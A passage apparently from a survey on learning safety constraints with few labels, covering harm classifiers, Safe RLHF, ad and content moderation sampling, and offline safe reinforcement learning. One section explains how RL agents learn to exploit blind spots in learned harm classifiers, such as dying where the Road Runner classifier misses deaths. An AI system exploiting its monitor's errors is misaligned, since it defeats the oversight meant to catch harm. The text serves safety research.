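Carefully choosing which states to label can also reduce the number of reward labels needed. In a simple two-room task, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent needed labels for about 3% of states to reach 95% of the performance it had with full feedback. On a large maze, choosing states by uncertainty alone took nearly 19 times as many labels as their method.

If a program can recognise the harm, labelling takes almost no human effort. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer, and an automatic detector checks for forbidden events after every action. If it finds even one, the whole run counts as unsafe. Because labelling is automatic, the number of labels hardly matters, but the detector can catch only the events its designers thought to forbid.

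Other work from 2026 tries to make the feedback more realistic. Earlier tests of ReQueST in 2D environments used a program in place of a person. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) has a real user label 50-step segments of a simulated driving task, so that ReQueST and the newer method learn from the same human feedback. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) infers safety from preferences that mix several unknown objectives, without assuming that people judge safety separately. This is closer to how people usually express preferences.

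### Why a good test score can be misleading

The early Road Runner classifier shows how a harm model can pass its test and then fail. Saunders and colleagues kept the person watching until the classifier did well on data it hadn't trained on. They also set its blocking threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible. But all the test cases came from the agent's first hours of play, and the agent that got past the classifier behaved differently.

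Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 deaths in early play happen in the open and one happens in the top corner. If the classifier recognises every death in the open and none in the corner, it misses 0.1% of deaths. A test with 300 deaths has a 74% chance of containing no corner death, in which case the classifier gets a perfect score. Once the agent learns that dying in the corner increases its reward, all of its deaths happen there, and the classifier misses every one. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the robot that learned to take the one hazardous route its model had missed.

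Training pushes the agent towards the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier catches a harmful action, the agent gets a penalty and tries that action less often. When the classifier misses one that earns a reward, the agent tries it more often. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier. The search succeeded only after the agent had played 800 times as many frames as the classifier had been trained on.

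This failure requires a classifier mistake that the agent can reach and a reward for exploiting it. The Pong classifier had no such mistake. The researchers tested it on an agent they had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the classifier still blocked every attempt. The zone is a range of paddle positions, so there is no unusual way to enter it. Haroon and Fleming remove the reward instead. Their policy copies the runs that the classifier selects and doesn't search for better ones, so it has little opportunity to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

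Even a small error in a simple learned rule can let a policy break the true rule without penalty. For the running cheetah, Yifru and Baheri report a learned speed limit of 3.35, while the true limit was 3.21. The learned rule classified every labeled run correctly, yet a policy could run at 3.3 and break the true limit at every step without being penalized. In practice, the cheetah rarely did so. A similar error may have mattered more for the circling robot, which gets more reward the farther out it circles. The learned rule put the right-hand boundary at 1.06 instead of 1.00. It misclassified only 2.5% of labeled runs, but the final policy averaged 8.4 violations per run, compared with 1.4 for a policy trained on the true rule.

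The guarantee that RLSF's errors are all false alarms doesn't rule this out either. Chirra and colleagues assume in their proof that every state appears in the labeled data, but an agent searching for rewards can reach states missing from that data.

The source of the labels therefore matters a great deal. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulator that lacked some feature of the real task. In one game, the agent learned to catch falling fruit, but in the "real" version some of the fruit was dangerous and the agent couldn't tell which. A model then learned from a simulated oracle's labels to predict where the agent's behavior would lead to mistakes. The researchers scored the model by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

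The model scored 0.99 with labels on randomly chosen states, but only about 0.48 with labels from demonstrations or from corrections of the agent's play. A good demonstrator stays away from dangerous fruit, so demonstrations contain almost no information about what to do near it, which is where the agent will be. Random states cover everything, but the researchers note that people wouldn't realistically give feedback that way.

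Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the agent use the model to decide when to ask for help. They tested this in a version of the game Flappy Bird with an oracle that objected only to serious mistakes. An agent that never asked for help scored −316. With a model trained on corrections, the agent asked in 14% of steps and scored −125. Another model was trained on demonstrations, with the oracle also reviewing each difference between its own actions and the agent's. With that model, the agent asked in only 5% of steps and scored −373, which was worse than never asking, because the model had learned that the first steps towards the danger were safe.

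Corrections did better because they came from situations the agent got into. For the same reason, RLSF, TraCeS and the method of Yifru and Baheri all query the oracle again as the policy changes. Before policy training began, the harm models of Low and colleagues classified 89% to 97% of unseen runs correctly. The researchers treat this range only as a reference point, because the models keep learning from new runs throughout training.

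But if labeling has to continue, the person can't leave after 4.5 hours, and the labour formula applies again, now to a much more careful agent. At Road Runner's final rate of one death in 10,000 frames, a person who needs 0.8 seconds per frame would have to watch for more than two hours to find each death the classifier missed.

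## Do pretrained language models need fewer labels to recognise harm?

The agents described so far had to learn what harm is from sensor readings and labels alone. A language model has already learned a lot about fraud, threats and poisons from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A developer who wants a harm model for text, such as a filter for scam adverts, therefore doesn't need to teach the model what a threat is. The labels mainly show where a particular set of rules draws the line, for instance whether "Doctors hate this trick" counts as clickbait.

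### Moving a line the model already has

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three chat models that refused 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Chinese, but only 44% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The researchers recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) for harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages with plenty of text online. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored a prompt's harmfulness by its position along that direction.

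The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, often even when the model answered the harmful ones. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, so a cutoff set on the well-resourced languages was often too high. One or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were often enough to improve the cutoff. Using the same examples to estimate a new direction usually worked less well.

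As in the stairs problem, only one threshold on a line has to be found, so one or two labels are enough. Finding the line itself took a few thousand labels, since each of the ten languages had 260 harmful and 200 harmless training prompts. The method also worked better on some models than others. On a second multilingual test, the best classifier built on Google's Gemma model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93%, while one built on Meta's Llama reached 77% after seeing one calibration example.

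A developer can also put the examples in the prompt, without any training. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), three labeled examples per class raised a small model's accuracy at recognising six kinds of unsafe content from 50% to 80%. A model 70 times larger reached 87% with the same number of examples.

### Learning curves

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained a small pretrained model to recognise harmful prompts using 200, 2,000 or about 77,000 labels. They also tried adding unlabelled text, which the partly trained classifier labelled itself. They kept the labels it assigned with high confidence and trained it to give the same answer when another model had reworded the text. The table gives F1 scores on WildGuard, the dataset that supplied the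 training prompts, and on an older moderation dataset from OpenAI.

| Labels | WildGuard | WildGuard, with unlabeled text | OpenAI set | OpenAI set, with unlabeled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.531 | 0.589 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| 77,013 | 0.870 | – | – | – |

Dinută and colleagues conclude that the model plateaus at around 2,000 labels. Improvement does slow after that, but increasing the number of labels to 77,000 still closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Judging a chatbot's responses was harder than judging prompts, with an F1 of 0.586 from 200 labels and 0.721 from 34,000.

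A Google tutorial shows a similar curve. A Gemma model trained on 200 examples from ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, reached an F1 of 0.80, and 800 examples raised it to 0.84. Google says its older ad-safety models often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of violating examples.

These counts don't include the work of finding the examples. Dinută and colleagues drew 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from a dataset that was already labeled. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, someone has to look through about 10,000 random texts to find 100 harmful ones.

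### Google's experiment with ad classifiers

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a way to avoid that search, using a form of active learning that Google applies to identify unsafe ads.

1. Give a language model a description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and have it label a large collection of ads.
2. Group similar ads together, separately for those the model called clickbait and those it called benign, and find where the groups overlap.
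3. In each overlap, pick pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, and send them to human experts. If there are too many, prefer pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. Retrain the model on some of the experts' labels and test it on the rest.
5. Repeat until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task, using two small models with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, roughly 95% of which were "benign".

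They measured success by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says "harmful". Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on every case. Two judges who each flag a random 5% of ads will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0.

| Model | Task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels | Kappa between experts |
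|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a lot, though it stayed well short of the experts. The smaller model did not improve on its earlier score, but it matched that score with a tiny fraction of the labels. Perhaps the larger model had more knowledge that training on the labels could use, but two models are too few to establish that.

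The experiment used 250 to 450 training labels, 220 to 400 times fewer than 100,000. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, which Krause and Chang say needed up to 10,000 times less data for the same or better quality. They give no label counts or scores for those models.

The 220 to 400 labels don't include another 150 to 250 per task used for testing, and pairs of experts rated the training ads. The crowd data contained about 5,000 harmful examples. The expert sets were about 40% harmful, so they contained roughly 100 to 180, or about 28 to 50 times fewer.

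It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the ads well. The two training sets differed in who labeled them as well as in which ads they contained, and the crowd workers' labels agreed poorly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one). A third group of models, trained on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have separated the two effects. In Krause and Chang's experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. That can't be a sharp boundary, since the larger model improved on the harder task with expert labels at 0.78.

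### Written rules instead of labels

If labels only mark the line between harmful and acceptable text, a developer could try describing that line in words instead. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports on two models that take a written content policy as input and classify whether a text breaks it. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting new labels.

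In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to apply several content policies to each text at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5, then a much larger flagship. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. These results are from October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

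OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform models given written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends written rules mainly when a harm is new or changing, or when a developer has too few examples to train on. Google has also used written rules to moderate ads. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces most human labeling of images with written descriptions of forbidden content. A companion paper, *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, has a model look up similar past cases before it classifies an ad, which lets Google act on a new kind of violation within days.

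Rules and examples can also work together. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a language model sorted texts into toxic, spam, negative and benign. It could usually tell the harmful kinds apart, and when it misclassified a harmful text, it tended to label it benign. Fuller descriptions of the categories helped considerably once the prompt also included at least 12 examples. This fits the idea that the model can distinguish kinds of harm but lacks a clear boundary between harmful and benign text.

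OpenAI's internal rule-reading model is slow because it reads the rules for each text, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts it checks. Harmful texts can then be missed at either stage. If the classifiers catch 90% of harmful texts and the model catches 90% of those, 19% of all harmful texts still get through.

### Training a chatbot against a harm model

A harm model for text can also supply the cost in a CMDP. The prompt is the state, the chatbot's response is the action, and the way it chooses responses is the policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give responses with a high predicted reward. This combines helpfulness and harm in one number, so a gain in helpfulness can outweigh harm, as when the robot crushes a cable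 to reach more dirt.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Crowd workers marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm judgements trained a cost model C, which satisfies

P(response A is more harmful than response B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

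P(response A is unsafe) = σ(C(A)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Rankings alone say which responses are worse but not which are acceptable, since adding 5 to every cost would leave the first formula unchanged. The safe-or-unsafe labels put the boundary at zero.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. That was hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted the penalty weight λ during training. As in any CMDP, many very safe responses can then offset a dangerous one. In the second and third rounds of training they set the limit at −3, which leaves a margin but doesn't remove the problem.

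Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Each round began with new labels on the latest chatbot's responses, which helps the cost model stay accurate at recognising harm as the chatbot changes. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. From the second round on, researchers attacked the chatbot and added the prompts that worked, which probably made the responses harder to classify.

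Crowd workers labelling safety agreed with each other only 66.5% of the time, though this was up from 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so the kappa for these labels would be well below the 0.8 that Krause and Chang wanted. The training still worked, perhaps because it could push the chatbot in the right direction without every judgement being right.

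*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained chatbot is to meet its limit, and adds one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the chatbot writes, without changing its weights.

Collecting harmful examples is much less dangerous with a language model than with a robot, whose mistakes can cause physical damage. A language model's bad responses go to paid annotators, and most of the harm is to the people who have to read them.

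### What the scores leave out

Many of these results come from tests in which harm is common. Suppose a classifier catches 87% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 13% of harmless ones. On a test that is half harmful, its F1 is 0.87. In 10,000 real texts of which 1% are harmful, the same classifier catches 87 of the 100 harmful ones but raises 1,287 false alarms, so its F1 falls to 0.12.

Accuracy is misleading when harm is rare, because a model that never flags anything still scores well. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trains classifiers to monitor chatbots as they write. Only 3.7% of the prompt-response pairs in its data are harmful, so it puts more weight on measures for the harmful class alone.

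Kappa doesn't show the miss rate either. If experts call 40 of 100 test ads harmful, one model might miss 17 of them and wrongly flag 3 other ads, while another misses 5 and wrongly flags 17. Both would have a kappa of 0.56, the best score in Google's experiment, but the first would miss 42.5% of the harmful ads and the second 12.5%, which is a large difference for a safety layer.

Google's test cases were also the confusing ads that the selection loop had picked, so the scores don't show how the models perform on ordinary traffic. Experts see an ad only if it is similar to another that the model labeled differently, so they never see a new kind of scam if the model labels it and everything similar to it as benign. Pretraining helps with such a scam only if the pretraining text described something like it.

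Labels that come from a model can repeat its mistakes. Aziz and colleagues used a language model to judge whether chatbots had refused a request, then had people check 600 of its answers. It was right on 92.5%, but it reported refusals that hadn't happened more often than it missed real ones, which makes a chatbot's handling of harmful requests look better than it is. In another example, from the learning-curve table, a classifier started with 2,000 labels and labelled the rest of the data itself. This raised its score on WildGuard but lowered its score on OpenAI's set from 0.659 to 0.585. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled text, which all came from WildGuard, wasn't varied enough.

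### Counting rare violations with a weighted sample

A developer who wants to know how much harm is getting through needs an unbiased sample, but a random one contains very little harm. Dobi and colleagues solve this at Pinterest by letting an existing risk model decide how likely each post is to enter the sample, without letting it decide what counts as a violation. A post with C views and a risk score s gets the weight

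w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

and its chance p of selection on each draw is its share of the total weight. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the sample favours popular and risky posts. The small number ε keeps posts with a risk score near zero from dropping out altogether. A language model then labels each sampled post Y = 1 if it breaks the rules and Y = 0 if it doesn't, and the estimated share of views that went to violations is

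Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p).

Dividing by p corrects for the uneven sampling, because a post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. A poor risk model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In a year of daily use, the weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone, for the same number of labels.

That doesn't mean Pinterest needs 6 to 11 times fewer labels. Suppose a million posts have one view each and 5,000 of them break the rules. The risk model rates 10,000 posts as risky, including 4,000 of the violations. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about five violations. If the weights make half of the sample come from the risky posts, it contains about 200 violations from that group, each standing for 20 posts. But the estimate is only as precise as one from labelling about 2,400 random posts. Nearly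 all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 violations among the other 990,000 posts, because each one that is sampled stands for 1,980 posts.

Dobi and colleagues track this loss of precision and adjust the weights to limit it. They also warn that more labels don't help when the main problem is an ambiguous rule or a labeler that misreads it.

The risk model in this example misses 20% of violations, but the weighted sample often fails to reveal this. About 60% of the time, the 500 labels on low-risk posts turn up no violations, which makes the miss rate look like zero. Finding ten of the missed violations would take about 9,900 labels on low-risk posts. Pinterest can label that many, since it labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area it describes, but only because a language model assigns the labels. Violations that the language model also misses won't be counted.

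## What can be learned from historical data without new trials?

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't add to it. Each record gives a state, the action the behaviour policy took, the reward and cost, and the next state. The agent does no harm while it learns, but it has evidence only about actions already taken. The value of the records therefore depends more on their coverage, the range of states and actions they include, than on their number.

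A careful owner's log has no records of the vacuum cleaner rolling forward at the top of the stairs, and a longer log doesn't help. Actions that appear only once or twice cause a different problem, as Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes found in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). They trained agents on a 25-square grid with four moves, using records from a behaviour policy that made some moves very rarely. A standard method estimated the transition probabilities from the records and chose the policy that looked best. It sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from very large datasets, because a rare move that had happened to turn out well looked like a good one. When the researchers collected the data with random moves instead, the same method became reliable with only 100 trajectories.

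Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, C. Let d_old(s, a) be the share of steps in which the behaviour policy is in state s and takes action a, and let d_new(s, a) be the same share for the new policy. Then C is the smallest number for which

d_new(s, a) ≤ C × d_old(s, a) for every s and a.

If the new policy is identical to the old one, C is 1. If the owner rolls forward on the landing in one step out of 10,000 and the new policy would do so in one out of 100, C is at least 100. A million recorded steps would then contain about 100 examples of this move, while the new policy would make it about 10,000 times in the same number of steps. If the owner never made the move, C is infinite, however long the log is.

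### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to predict how a new policy would perform from another policy's records. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

w = π_new(a_1|s_1)/π_old(a_1|s_1) × π_new(a_2|s_2)/π_old(a_2|s_2) × …,

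where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The estimated return is the average of w × R(τ) over the recorded runs. This estimate is right on average, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one takes, and that its probabilities are known. For a human driver, somebody has to estimate those probabilities from the log.

Multiplying the probability ratios from every step makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the new policy always takes a certain action at each of 20 steps, and the old policy took it half the time. The new policy is then twice as likely to take each action, so a run that matches at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other run has a weight of zero. In 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that none matches, and the estimated return is then zero. If one does match, the estimate is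 about 105 times that run's return. The estimate is correct on average over all possible datasets, but no single dataset of this size gives an estimate close to the true value.

When no historical runs match a new policy, an estimate of zero harm is dangerous because it makes the untested policy look perfectly safe. A developer can make the estimate err on the side of caution by measuring safety instead, scoring each run 1 if it contains no harm and 0 if it does. The estimated safety is then zero, and the policy fails.

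According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. In the example, the estimate would then equal the return of the one matching run, which is more sensible but still depends on a single record. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound from this estimator for problems with only one decision, where the weights don't multiply over time.

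For longer problems, *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) replaces the product with an estimate of how often the new policy would be in each state at each step. Many runs can pass through the same state, so a run can be useful without matching from start to finish. The paper's error bound grows polynomially with run length, whereas Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that methods based on the product can need exponentially more data. Reweighting still cannot supply records of actions that the old policy never took.

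### Deploying only what passes a test

An uncertain estimate is still useful if the developer knows how uncertain it is. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return without running it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published the same year, they use such bounds to decide whether to replace the old policy:

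1. Divide the recorded runs into a training set and a test set.
2. Search the training set for a policy that looks better than the old one.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return.
4. Deploy the new policy only if this bound is above a minimum ρ₋, such as the old policy's return. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

The user chooses ρ₋ and δ, and the method returns a policy with a true return below ρ₋ with probability at most δ.

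One way to calculate the bound, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses for single decisions, is the empirical Bernstein inequality. For n weighted returns with mean m, variance v and a largest possible value of b, it gives

lower bound = m − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the weights in the 20-step example make b about a million. Just bringing the last term below 0.1 would then take about 90 million runs. If the new policy were at most 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action, b would be 6.7 and that term would need only about 580 runs. Small changes to a policy are therefore much easier to approve than large ones.

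Better estimators relax this limit somewhat. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses learned models of the environment to get bounds from far less data than the method it describes as the best of its time, which tailors its bound to the distribution of importance-weighted returns. However, the confidence levels of the model-based bounds are only approximate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a learned model with importance weights. In its tests on a simulated hill-climbing car, plain importance sampling led to much smaller improvements than this combination, mainly because it couldn't be used to approve policies that differed much from the old one.

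When a developer makes a large change through many small, approved ones, each round adds its own chance of a mistake. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound on the chance of at least one mistake in k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the bound for a single round. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas notes that the true limit may be lower, but the rounds share training data, so it isn't proved that they behave like independent trials.

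### Copying the old policy where records are thin

The test above accepts or rejects a whole policy. Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), instead limits changes to individual actions, based on how often the records show each action being taken in each state. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. The new policy gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

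Suppose that on the landing, the owner stops the robot half the time, turns it 49% of the time and rolls it forward 1% of the time. In 500 records, rolling forward appears about five times. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps rolling forward at 1% and divides the other 99% between stopping and turning. The 1% stays fixed whether all five records went well or all five ended in a fall. A variant lets the new policy take rarely recorded actions less often than the old policy did. It was both safer and better in most of the experiments, but the proof no longer applies.

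The guarantee for the original version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − Δ.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and Δ is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. The discount factor γ makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Setting Δ to zero and solving for the threshold gives

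N∧ = 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ).

The term 2^S makes the threshold grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. It appears because an action might lead to any state, and estimating many probabilities at once takes more data. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent landed in the first state, if not, whether it landed in the second, and so on. This changes only the proof, so developers can run the same algorithm on the same data. The last factor in the threshold becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

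For a problem with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds per state-action pair:

| States | Original threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues tighten the bound further by using the exact distribution of a yes-or-no estimate. The threshold for 100 states is still over 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

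Experimenters therefore choose a much lower threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 because it seemed the best compromise. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, with δ = 0.1, a threshold of 10 gives a permitted loss of nearly 180 before subtracting Δ. No return on that grid can exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty, but the method still worked. Laroche and colleagues ran their procedure 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs. By this measure, SPIBB's policies were almost always at least as good as the old policy, whereas the standard method's were often far worse. A neural-network version, which counts similar states together, also improved on the old policy for steering a simulated helicopter, while an ordinary network trained on the same records did worse than the old policy on average.

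Knowing something about the structure of a problem can reduce the data needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from states that share an unknown probability. For example, if the robot's wheels slip equally often on every tile, a slip in the kitchen is also evidence about how often they slip in the bathroom. In two of their test problems, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100. But a wrong estimate then affects every pooled state, and the worst runs lost more than they did with ordinary SPIBB. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke note in *Deep SPI* (2025) that most guarantees of this kind cover only problems small enough to list every state in a table.

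"Safe" in all of these results means "not much worse than the old policy". If the old policy knocked over a vase every week, a new policy trained with SPIBB can do the same without breaking the guarantee. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds an explicit limit on harm. The method calculates a range for each transition probability, assumes the worst values in every range, and removes actions after which the agent could no longer reach its target safely with high enough probability. In most tests on four benchmarks, this prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case returns, especially with little data.

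The ranges are wide, however. With N records of an action, each estimated probability may be off by √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) in either direction. At δ = 0.001, an action with 1,000 records and no falls could still have about a 6% chance of a fall. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give narrower ranges. They also assume that the developer already knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, information that a careful operator's log lacks.

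### Pessimism about cost

Methods for larger problems usually replace counts with some form of pessimism. They assume that unfamiliar actions are worse than they look, so they use low estimates of reward and high estimates of harm. An action with ten harmless records could still be harmful up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence, while the limit for an action with 3,000 harmless records is 0.1%. A pessimistic agent uses these upper limits, so it avoids actions with few records even if none of them led to harm.

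Too much pessimism produces useless policies. In a grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues, a method that planned for the worst case learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a common test for such methods, called DSRL. It has over 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks, including robot control and driving. The table below gives average reward and cost for some of the methods on 23 representative tasks. Costs are multiples of the limit, so 1 or less is acceptable, and each is averaged over three limits. BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable penalty for cost to an existing offline method. CPQ assigns high costs to actions unlike those in the data. CDT is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the desired reward and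 cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward, cost) | Bullet robots (reward, cost) | Driving (reward, cost) | Tasks with cost below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all runs | 0.34, 2.30 | 0.57, 3.35 | 0.49, 2.09 | 6 of 23 |
| Copy only safe runs | 0.27, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.84 | 0.20, 1.20 | 19 of 23 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41, 2.88 | 0.70, 3.70 | 0.51, 1.01 | 7 of 23 |
| CPQ | 0.36, 3.15 | 0.17, 1.03 | −0.06, 0.05 | 11 of 23 |
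| CDT | 0.48, 1.01 | 0.66, 1.08 | 0.34, 0.59 | 13 of 23 |

Copying the safe runs met the cost limit most often, though it earned less reward than CDT. CPQ was too cautious to drive, but had up to 12 times the permitted cost on tasks where a robot presses buttons. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors matter more when there is a limit, because the penalty vanishes if the cost estimate is slightly too low, and the agent does very little if it is too high. Most methods had lower costs when trained on more of the data.

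The datasets are also far more informative than an ordinary log. Liu and colleagues made them by training many agents with different cost limits, then removed some of the similar runs while keeping a wide range of rewards and costs. The data therefore include many examples of harm, with the true cost recorded at every step.

### LexiSafe and its sample bound

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy to minimise cost while staying close to the behaviour policy, then to maximise reward with an adjustable penalty for cost. It learns only from actions in the records, and when it estimates future cost, it penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When there are several kinds of harm, it handles the most serious first, such as collisions before traffic violations. On a selection of DSRL tasks, Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance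 than earlier methods.

They also derive a bound on the number of records needed to bring both the excess cost and the lost reward below ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

N = (T⁴/ε²) × d × L × max(c²C_safe, r²C_perf),

where T = 1/(1 − γ), d is the number of weights in the neural network, L is its number of layers, and c and r are the largest cost and reward in one step. C_safe and C_perf are the concentrability coefficients for the two phases of training. Doubling either the network's weights or both coefficients doubles the number of records, and doubling the horizon T multiplies it by 16. An agent that can collect fresh samples wherever it needs them avoids the factor C, though guaranteeing a cost limit still takes many samples.

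The bound is 3 trillion records when T = 100, the network is small (10,000 weights in three layers), and every other quantity equals 1. All of DSRL has at most about 75 million steps, so the bound shows how the need for data grows but is not a realistic estimate of how much a project requires.

A more serious gap is that the bound covers the policy's cost at the end of the safety phase but its reward after the reward phase. Yang and colleagues assume that the reward phase preserves safety, and the penalty for cost encourages this, but the bound doesn't limit the cost of the policy that a developer would deploy.

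### How the starting data affect later learning

Developers often use old records to give an agent a safe start before it continues learning by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) tested how much data this takes. Their agents had to steer a point around a block or through a narrow passage, mostly from camera images. The starting data included runs that reached the goal and runs deliberately steered into an obstacle, because the agents needed both kinds to learn where they could safely go.

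In the simplest task, the agent needed at least 125 demonstrations to earn any reward. With fewer, its first policy often missed the goal, and each failure shrank the set of states that its model classified as safe. After 50 updates this set was practically empty, and the agent stayed at the start. In a harder version, where the agent controlled acceleration instead of speed, no amount of data the researchers tried was enough.

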